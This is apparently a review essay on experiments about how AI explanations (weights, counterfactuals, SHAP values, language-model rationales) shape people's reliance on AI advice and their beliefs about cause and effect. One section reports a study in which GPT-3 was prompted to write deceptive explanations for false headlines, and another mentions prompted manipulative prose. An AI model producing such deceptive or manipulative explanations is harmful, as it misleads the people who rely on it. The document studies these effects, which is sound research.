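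Explanations seem useful for more than verification, however. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiment, they saw from the weights that the model put a high value on bathrooms regardless of the other features, so they knew which apartments it would overprice without having to verify a particular prediction. Visible weights can help someone who has time to look for a model's weaknesses, such as a developer or an auditor, even if they distract someone who is pricing one apartment after another.

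Fok also separates two standards for appropriate reliance. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the advice someone followed turned out to be right. Under the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if following the advice was sensible given how well the person and the AI could be expected to do. A loan officer who follows a system that is usually better than she is may be using a good strategy, even when the system makes a mistake.

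### Counterfactuals with a range

A newer type of counterfactual explanation gives a range instead of a single change, such as "With a living area between 90 and 100 square meters, the AI would have predicted €50,000 less." Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges work better. They randomly assigned 236 people estimating Dutch house prices to see no explanation, SHAP values, single-point counterfactuals or ranges.

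Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation, and learned the true price each time. Then they saw 20 houses without this help and guessed both the true price and the AI's prediction. Finally, for each of 30 houses, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or estimate it themselves. Röber and colleagues counted each time a participant chose the AI as reliance.

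People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations, but those who had seen single-point counterfactuals or SHAP values did not. The effect of ranges appeared only for houses with complete information. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, all groups relied on the AI more than half the time and did not differ significantly.

The evidence is thin for Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are superior. They found no significant differences between the types of explanation, and an explanation with a significant effect isn't necessarily better than one whose effect narrowly misses significance. In the first 20 houses, ranges reduced pricing errors by an estimated 0.164 on a standardized scale, which was significant, while single-point counterfactuals reduced them by an estimated 0.123, which was not (p = .079). A larger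 study could easily find that the two work about equally well.

The additional reliance may have been appropriate by the strategy-graded standard, because people tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves than when they left it to the AI.

However, the experiment can't show that ranges helped people judge when to rely on the AI. When participants made their choice, they saw the details of the house but not the AI's prediction or an explanation, so they were relying on an impression they had formed earlier. Everyone also used the same AI, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether the trust was warranted would require varying the AI's accuracy.

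The people who saw ranges also didn't understand the AI measurably better, since they were no better than the others at guessing its predictions. They had priced the first 20 houses more accurately, but they could have done so just by staying closer to the AI's prediction, which was already on the screen.

### What small online tasks can show

Nearly all of these participants were online workers who earned a few dollars for tasks that mattered little to them. Such experiments are good at establishing cause and effect because researchers know the right answers, control the AI's mistakes and recruit hundreds of people, which would be very hard to do in a bank or a hospital. The experiments can also refute general claims. If seeing a model's actual weights made apartment buyers' errors worse in three experiments, then transparency doesn't guarantee that people will catch a model's mistakes.

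These experiments are much less informative about how often professionals follow wrong advice. The maze study with bonuses shows that even a 50-cent stake changes people's behavior. A loan officer who would have to answer for a bad loan might check more carefully than an online worker, or less carefully if she has forty files to clear and has already seen hundreds of similar explanations. None of the experiments followed people for more than a single task.

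Expertise could also either reduce or increase people's reliance on a model. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. An experienced estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, with or without a warning. But an agent might be quicker to accept an explanation that mentions the right things, such as location and floor area, without checking whether they justify the price.

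The pattern of mistakes also differs. The simulated and real AI systems in the review, meal and maze tasks were wrong on between 16% and 25% of questions, often enough for people to expect errors. Several experiments also told participants the right answers during training or after each decision, so they could learn how far to trust the AI. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and if she follows the system's advice to refuse an applicant, she will probably never learn whether that person would have repaid.

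## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Chatbots now routinely explain their answers in writing. These explanations may be neither correct nor faithful to how the chatbot reached its answer. In most experiments so far, they made people more confident in the AI or more willing to follow it, but did not help them notice its mistakes. An experiment with logic questions is the main exception.

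### Visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with university students in science and technology. The first two used puzzles in which students work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. For half of the session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer and a short written explanation. For the other half, a neural network trained on these puzzles gave the answer, and a heatmap showed which parts of the panels had affected it.

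| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. Both increases were statistically significant. The explanations didn't help the students spot the AI's mistakes either. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were right before they saw the explanation, and the same percentage were right afterward. When the AI was right, the figure fell from 64.8% to 62.0%.

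These figures combine rationales with heatmaps, and 27 people are too few to rule out a small benefit. The students had also answered twice before seeing any explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change again. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, the least confident students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%.

The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone and got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The other four groups saw answers from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten, and their accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%. A rationale, a heatmap or a list of probabilities for the eight options made no significant difference to accuracy.

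Students who read rationales accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so the rationale group corrected 13 out of 80 and the probability group corrected 30. The test for a difference in corrections across all the groups that saw AI answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), although the gap between these two groups looks large.

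Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because Claude wrote the rationales and the specialized network produced the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 60% by choosing ten puzzles separately for each group, so the groups could have faced different puzzles and mistakes. Claude also had trouble counting shapes, so the researchers gave it the counts for some puzzles. The students may have corrected fewer mistakes because of the rationales, or because Claude's mistakes were harder to spot.

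### Logic questions

The third experiment used questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), with ChatGPT-5 as the AI. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten, and each group had 20 students.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
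| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The accuracy formula reproduces the last row: 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. Of the 24-point gain over the answer alone, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. So the explanations did more than persuade students to agree with the AI. The students who read them were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

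These students rejected 10.8% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, they would outperform the AI only if it were right less than about 81% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would score about 87% and would do better to accept all of its answers.

This result warrants caution because the groups were small and the students may not represent other users. The paper also reports the same test statistic (H = 22.30) for the differences in corrections and in accuracy. Two different measures would hardly ever give the same value, so one of them is probably a copying error. Separate comparisons between the groups support the gain in accuracy, but it is unclear whether the correction rates differed by more than chance.

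ChatGPT-5's advantage may come more from how much of the question its explanations covered than from who wrote them. Cohen and colleagues' prompt asked for a sentence or two about every answer option, so when ChatGPT-5's recommendation was wrong, a student could also read a comment on the right option. The expert explanations came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had kept them to about two sentences each.

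An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, which fits the puzzle results better than the LSAT results. The current title refers to different strategies for different tasks. The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because readers of a puzzle rationale have to translate sentences back into shapes. But the model, the explanations and the probabilities also differed between the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

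A larger experiment had less encouraging results on LSAT questions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered, read advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Some people saw the advice with a warning to verify it, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some as guidance that didn't state the answer.

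All three changes reduced overreliance, as intended, but mostly by making people follow less of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after judging it correctly.

Bo and colleagues had no group that saw the answer without reasons, so their experiment can't show what the written reasons contributed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) later summarized the results, reporting that the advice raised accuracy on the LSAT questions by 10%, but people still did 4% worse than the language model alone. The students who beat ChatGPT-5 by more than 12 points may therefore be unusual, though an experiment with two questions is a weak basis for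 comparison.

### More persuasive prose

Marusich and colleagues tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether school students would pass a course, and half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person, such as age, absences or education, along with GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw a paragraph defending the prediction, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

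The paragraphs appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage skimming. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy (p = .44), but explanations did affect how often people followed the AI. People who read neutral paragraphs followed it significantly more than people who saw only the prediction. The increase was smaller for persuasive paragraphs, where it fell just short of significance, and smallest for extremely persuasive ones. The prompts for the extremely persuasive paragraphs produced exaggerated and manipulative language, which readers may have found unconvincing.

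In a further analysis that they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones. People without explanations followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. With explanations, the rate of following wrong predictions rose at least as much as the rate of following right ones.

GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so following its predictions five percentage points more often, whether they were right or wrong, would raise accuracy by only about two points. A gain that small would be hard to detect even with 320 people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the paragraphs didn't improve people's judgment than that they didn't affect accuracy at all.

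People also took longer with the extremely persuasive paragraphs, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. About 23% of people who read either persuasive style were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 31% of those who read neutral paragraphs or none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Readers had little chance to test an argument in this task. They could confirm from the table that a student had missed only two classes, but the table didn't show whether the student had passed.

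### Longer prose

An explanation can also gain credibility just by being longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The questions were either multiple-choice, from fields such as science and law, or short trivia. Few participants would have known the answers, so they had to judge mainly from what the model wrote.

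The researchers measured how well these judgments separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6.

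The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their prose didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were 24 to 34. The briefest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in the answer after a short explanation than after none, and most confident after a long one. But they told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with the nine-word versions (0.57).

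Both scores are lower than in the first experiments, probably because the researchers assigned the expressions of certainty without regard to the models' real confidence. When they looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence, people's judgments were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Better judgments about the AI still didn't produce better answers. Participants also gave their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People who correctly doubt an answer still need a way to find a better one. The models in these experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but people's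 preference for longer explanations may not be.

### Explanations for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how a language model's arguments for false claims affect people's beliefs. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and people could revise their answer. Half saw only the label, and the rest also saw a reason for it. About half of the feedback was wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

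The researchers generated the reasons with GPT-3, an early language model. They asked it to complete the sentence "This is true because" for false headlines and "This is false because" for true ones, then selected the most coherent results.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and that adding an explanation raised it by a further 0.32 points. For true headlines, wrong labels lowered belief, and explanations lowered it further.

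Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point but down by three. If people start out mostly right, wrong explanations can move their ratings further than correct ones can. Comparing the same wrong label with and without a reason avoids this problem, so that comparison is the stronger evidence that written explanations can spread mistakes.

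The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without making the AI's verdict true. People were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation had this flaw. Readers can notice the flaw without knowing any facts about the topic, but they can't detect a false premise in a valid argument by checking its logic.

Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from deceptive explanations, nor did self-reported knowledge of the topic. In the earlier version, people who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading deceptive explanations.

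That version also included trivia statements, and the labels on at least one example appear to be reversed. In the explanation marked "honest", an aircraft's black box is matte black, and in the one marked "deceptive" it is bright orange, which is the real color of flight recorders. The published paper relies only on the headlines, but the example shows that an explanation can easily mislead even people who are checking it.

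### Explanations beside the evidence

People reading those headlines had nothing to compare the explanations with. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and could open the evidence, two documents per claim, with one click. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. According to the documents, this claim distorted a quotation, and a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy within three years.

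Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. A percentage showed how certain the AI was. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| | Explained verdict | Explained certainty | No real explanation |
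|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. But far fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation, and participants' comments suggest that some treated it as a summary. Others used the documents to catch the AI misreading its evidence.

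Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence helped people judge the AI and may have kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because everyone had access to the evidence. Even with the documents a click away, people used about 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts.

After the task, participants rated their trust in the system. Those who trusted it more relied more on its explanations, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same finding from this experiment. Those who trusted it less said they had used the evidence more often (r = −.29). The direction of influence is uncertain. One participant checked the AI's claims out of distrust, while another came to distrust the AI after seeing its decision contradict the evidence.

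The same experiment's correlation of .425 between trust and following the AI's advice now looks less reliable. Warren and colleagues also report the correlation within each of the three groups, and all three are negative. The overall correlation could then be positive only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance. They didn't differ significantly in either, so either the overall correlation or the group correlations probably have the wrong sign.

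### Explanations that cite the question

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On part of each quiz, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, before making a final choice.

When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, the players said nitrogen. One AI system reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other explained why the answer was nitrogen, with 87% confidence. The players kept their answer. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can tell which answer is right.

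The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. The final answers beat both picking one of the AI answers at random (59.4%) and always picking a right AI answer when there was one (77.6%). When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players gave up wrong answers 12% more often.

Gor and colleagues didn't assign explanations at random, and they acknowledge that the 12% may not reflect a causal relationship. A better AI system might both cite clues and give right answers that players would have accepted anyway. The researchers also used recordings of the games to judge what had led teams to revise their answers. They attributed 54.8% of these decisions to agreement between the AI systems, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, and only 4.4% to explanations.

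The players also didn't always judge explanations by the qualities that best predicted a right answer. The researchers used a language model to score how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. Either score alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right with more than 70% accuracy. The players' choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or shared words with the question. Only one feature, how firmly the explanation rested on evidence, was among the best predictors of both right answers and the players' choices.

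### Different ways to lay out the reasoning

The layout of an explanation could matter as much as its content in helping readers find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format and kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They then planted one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the explanations. Participants had to say whether each explanation contained an error and, if so, where.

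| Format | Preferred by | False alarms when there was no error | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

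The remaining 10% of participants had no preference. Lim and colleagues emphasize that people preferred structured formats but checked plain steps more accurately. However, only two more people preferred the plan (13) than plain steps (11). Participants gave plain steps the highest ratings for how far they would rely on the reasoning and how easy it was to understand, so in this case the format they rated highest was also the one they checked most accurately.

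The false alarms are weak evidence too. Each person checked each format only once, and the percentages come from two false alarms in 26 readings of plain steps and five in 24 readings of the smaller problems. Chance could easily produce that difference. The difference in locating errors is much larger, at least between plain steps and the plan or the template, but it may still depend on where the researchers put the errors or on differences in the formats' length and wording.

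A plan can make an explanation look organized without making any step easier to verify. In a separate task, participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer, and they disagreed most about explanations built on a template.

These participants found 95.5% of the planted errors when they had a clear list of steps, but the researchers had also told them to look for mistakes. Somebody who consults a chatbot to save time may not check its answer for errors.

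### When readers can check the prose

Fok argues that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. If so, written rationales should work best when readers have the relevant material at hand, and many of the results fit this. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and some quiz players already know the facts behind the clues. People judging unfamiliar facts, future grades or headlines shown on their own had no such material, and written explanations made them more confident or more likely to accept the AI's answer without making them better at judging whether it was right.

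Other results don't fit so well. The visual puzzles also contained everything needed to find the answer, yet rationales didn't improve accuracy. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, short arguments about LSAT questions made people more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong. The fact-checkers had two relevant documents, but explanations didn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

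Even when readers have the material at hand, an explanation therefore has to make checking the answer easier than solving the problem, as in the maze experiments. A comment on each LSAT option might do this by showing the reader what to look for in the passage, while a description of shapes might be as hard to follow as the puzzle itself. This would explain the difference between the two tasks, but nobody measured how much effort either kind of explanation saved.

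Prose explanations may also make people less inclined to check the evidence, even as they make checking easier. The fact-checkers who saw explanations opened less of the evidence. This saves time and does no harm if the explanation is a good summary, but if it misrepresents the evidence, people who found the summary sufficient are the most likely to miss the problem.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving everyone the same LSAT questions and AI answers, with explanations written by the same model. Only some people would be able to reread the passage while reading the explanation. Within each group, some explanations would defend only the recommended answer and others would comment on every option. If checking against the passage helps, people who can't see it should correct fewer wrong answers, even if they accept just as many right ones. If comments on the other options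 help, people should correct more wrong answers with the fuller explanations, whether or not they can see the passage.

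## Experiments on what users come to believe about cause and effect

A loan officer can make a good decision with an AI's help and still form a false belief about cause and effect. Suppose an explanation tells her that ten years with one employer lowered an applicant's estimated risk. She approves the loan, and the applicant repays it. She then advises the next applicant to stay in his job because that will make him a safer borrower. An experiment on reliance would record only whether she followed the AI and whether she was right, so it would count her decision as a success.

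Explanations can fail to give people causal understanding in three ways. The loan officer may learn nothing and predict the system's next estimate no better than before. She may learn how the system behaves but nothing about borrowers, which would be enough for a software developer but not for someone who advises applicants. Or she may come to believe something false about borrowers, such as that staying in a job makes people repay.

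Researchers can test whether people have learned anything about an AI system by asking them to predict its outputs, and whether they have learned anything beyond the system by asking them about the world. To detect false beliefs about causes, researchers need to ask more specifically what would happen if somebody changed something.

### Expecting and recommending

Tešić and Hahn asked people about prediction and action separately. In the first of their two experiments, 93 people from the UK and Ireland imagined that their friend Tom had asked for advice on getting a higher salary. One group heard only that a range of factors are related to salary. A second group heard that an AI system predicts whether people earn at least £30,000 a year, roughly the UK median, and that it had predicted Tom earned less. A third group heard the same prediction and saw a counterfactual explanation for each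 factor. For instance, if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

Tešić and Hahn used nine factors. They chose some, such as an advanced degree and working in the public or private sector, because these plausibly affect pay. Others, such as owning a smart watch or an office plant, seemed irrelevant. Expensive haircuts, expensive clothes and a rented penthouse were more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one. The other two factors were hours of sleep and going skiing several times a year.

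For each factor, people answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether they would expect employees with that factor to have higher salaries. The other was whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary. For some questions, they had to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that a lack of either wouldn't affect their answers. Someone who thinks that people rent penthouses because they are well paid should give a high rating for expectation and a low one for recommendation.

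| | Would you expect a higher salary? | Would you recommend it to Tom? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction compared with no AI | Ratings changed (p = .03) | No clear difference (p = .74) |
| Prediction and explanation compared with prediction alone | No clear difference (p = .36) | Higher with explanation (p < .001) |

The explanations made people more willing to recommend an office plant, but did not clearly change how well they thought office plants predict salary. People treated a statement about what would change the prediction as a reason to think the same change would affect Tom's pay.

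The explanations did not clearly change how people rated recommendations about degrees and sectors (p = .12), which they already rated highly. The increase came from recommendations about the other seven factors, most of which were poor advice.

People can recommend something without believing it works. An office plant is cheap, so some participants may have thought it was worth a try. The instructions also said that the participant had found the AI while looking for ways to help Tom, which made its explanations sound like advice. But a bank's customers often read explanations for advice too, so the experiment may be realistic in this respect.

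The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the p-values overstate the evidence for it. Each of the 93 people rated nine factors, and the reported effect size fits the test result only if the test treated all 837 ratings as independent. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so these ratings provide less evidence than 837 ratings from different people would.

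### How much a warning corrects

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new people and added a note for half of each group. For people who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. The note appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before the questions.

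Without the note, people who saw explanations again gave higher recommendations than those who saw only the prediction (p = .02), but their expectations did not clearly differ (p = .31). People who saw explanations with the note gave significantly lower recommendations than those who saw explanations without it (p = .01), and their ratings were about the same as those of people who saw only the prediction.

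However, people who saw both an explanation and the warning note still gave different recommendations from people who had heard nothing about an AI (p = .002 or less in Tešić and Hahn's pairwise tests). In this experiment, hearing the prediction by itself also affected recommendations, and the note made no clear difference to people who saw only the prediction (p = .39). The note therefore removed most or all of the effect that the explanations had added, but not the effect of the prediction.

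With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the explanations that remained despite the warning. The warning was much more prominent than the small print on a loan decision, and people answered within minutes of reading it, so there is little reason to expect the same result when a company adds one line about correlation to its website.

### "If" compared with "because"

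Counterfactual explanations may encourage causal beliefs because people use counterfactuals to talk about causes in everyday life. Tešić and Hahn describe earlier research on a runner who loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People blame the painkiller more when they know another drug would have had no side effects, because they can then say the runner would have done better with the other drug.

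In four experiments with 720 people, published in 2023, psychologists at Trinity College Dublin compared counterfactual explanations with explanations that say "because". Participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used each person's weight and gender, how much they had drunk and over how long, and whether they had eaten. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, such as that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach.

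Other participants saw the same cases disguised as decisions about chemicals. Units of alcohol were relabeled as pH, and stomach fullness as an obscure technical rating, so people had little prior knowledge to draw on.

After rating how helpful each explanation was, participants saw 16 new cases without the app's decisions. In the first experiment, 177 people predicted those decisions. They had rated counterfactual explanations as clearly more helpful, but their predictions were equally accurate with either type. Their accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and only 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

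In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that each new case described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactuals made choices that matched the app's correct decisions more often (p = .03). They also rated the explanations as slightly more helpful, but that difference narrowly missed significance.

The first experiment isn't surprising by itself, because users' ratings often fail to match their test results. It is harder to explain why counterfactuals would improve people's own decisions but not their predictions. The researchers suggest that a counterfactual leads people to picture both what happened and what could have happened, and that this is particularly useful for planning their own actions.

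The results also fit a simpler explanation, that counterfactuals made people less cautious. People who had read counterfactuals were about 15 percentage points more accurate than those who had read "because" explanations when driving or handling the chemical was safe, but about 8 points less accurate when it was unsafe. This means they were more willing to go ahead in both situations.

Half of the cases were safe, so the gain on safe cases outweighed the loss on unsafe ones, and overall accuracy rose by about 3.5 points. If only a quarter had been safe, the same change in behavior would have lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Being less cautious affects people's decisions to drive but doesn't have to affect their predictions of an app's output, which would explain why only their own decisions changed. The two tasks were in separate experiments, so the difference between them could also be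 due to chance.

The other two experiments reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less put people over the limit. For alcohol, people's predictions matched the app's decisions only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They relied on what they already knew instead of what the app had shown them, so the false explanations didn't mislead them, but they also didn't learn how the faulty app behaved. For chemicals, people's predictions matched 52% of the time, so they had learned almost nothing about how the app worked.

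### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

The Dublin experiments checked people's answers against the app's decisions, so they couldn't show how people's beliefs about the world changed. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured such changes more directly by comparing people's decisions before and after they used an AI.

In their first study, 607 people played an investment game in which they could keep ten units of money or lend them to a stranger. Participants who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the stranger repaid the loan, and with nothing otherwise. The strangers were real people who had already decided whether to repay. Participants saw ten facts about each stranger, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was.

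Participants first made decisions about 10 borrowers on their own. They then decided about 20 more with an AI's predictions, and some also saw LIME explanations as colored bars. Finally, they decided about the first 10 again, without the AI. Nobody learned the results until the end, so any lasting change in their decisions had to come from the AI.

| Share of decisions that were right | Alone at first | With the AI | Alone afterward |
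|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

People who had seen only the AI's predictions weighed each fact about a borrower roughly as they had before. Those who had also seen explanations gave much more weight to competitiveness and patience, the two traits that most affected the AI's predictions. People had already thought that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, and the explanations reinforced this belief too strongly. Even when the AI predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, people with explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without explanations.

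The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so someone who read the prediction and then became more reluctant to lend after seeing a long bar for competitiveness was counting that trait twice. An explanation can therefore describe the system accurately and get the direction of a trait's effect right, yet still lead people to overestimate how much the trait matters.

Beliefs that conflicted with the AI were harder to change. At first, people gave the most weight to agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI's predictions. They gave it less weight while they could see the explanations, but went back to their original weighting when the explanations were gone.

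### Property experts and Green voters

The second study tested whether experience protects people from such changes. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people who worked in the German property industry to estimate the price per square meter of apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. Before and after pricing eight apartments, the experts stated how many euros each feature added to or subtracted from the price. While pricing them, they had either no help, an AI's predictions, or predictions with SHAP values.

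Their beliefs about each feature changed by an average of €166 without help, €165 with predictions and €299 with SHAP values. The researchers describe this change with a simple formula:

$$\text{new belief} = a \times \text{old belief} + (1-a) \times \text{explanation}$$

If a, the weight on the expert's old belief, is 1, she ignores the explanation, and if it is 0, she adopts it completely. The researchers found that SHAP values shifted roughly 25 percentage points of weight from the old belief to the explanation. Suppose an expert thought a high share of Green voters added €100, and the explanation gave €652. With a 75% weight on her old belief, her new estimate would be €238.

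When experts were confident, an explanation that matched their prior belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price had about three times as much influence as one that contradicted it. When they were less confident, whether the explanation matched their belief made no clear difference.

Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports existing beliefs. But it may be partly reasonable, because an experienced agent has some reason to doubt an AI that contradicts something she is sure of. The experiment can't fully separate bias from this kind of judgment.

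The beliefs also carried over to a different market. At the end, each expert priced an apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market from those in Frankfurt and Cologne.

| Average price estimate in Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 |
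| Predictions and SHAP values earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen SHAP values priced apartments in areas with a high share of Green voters almost €3,000 higher, on average, than those in areas with a low share. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had shown a gap of only about €1,265. Different experts priced the two types of apartment, and the averages come from small groups, so the exact difference is uncertain. The effect was also statistically weaker for apartments in areas with many Green voters. The explanations didn't significantly change the overall accuracy of the estimates, but they clearly influenced decisions in a city they didn't describe.

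These results do not show that the experts misunderstood causes. Apartments may well cost more in districts with many Green voters, perhaps because those districts are central or wealthy. An expert can use this pattern to estimate prices without believing that Green voting raises them. Bauer and colleagues asked how much each feature contributed to the price, and an expert could give the same answer with or without that belief.

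### When the information really is causal

An obvious remedy is to tell people the real causes. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this improves everyday choices. The researchers wrote the causal information themselves, based on standard guidance, so the experiments show how people use good causal information, not whether an AI can supply it.

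In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were to take a half-hour walk each weekend, maintain a healthy diet (the right answer), avoid friends or watch less television. Some people got no further information, while others read about the causes of weight gain or saw them in a diagram with arrows. Later experiments used questions about diabetes and retirement savings.

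| Question and participants | Right without causal information | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding weight gain, new participants | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Managing diabetes, people without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, new participants without diabetes | 66.9% | 86.6% |
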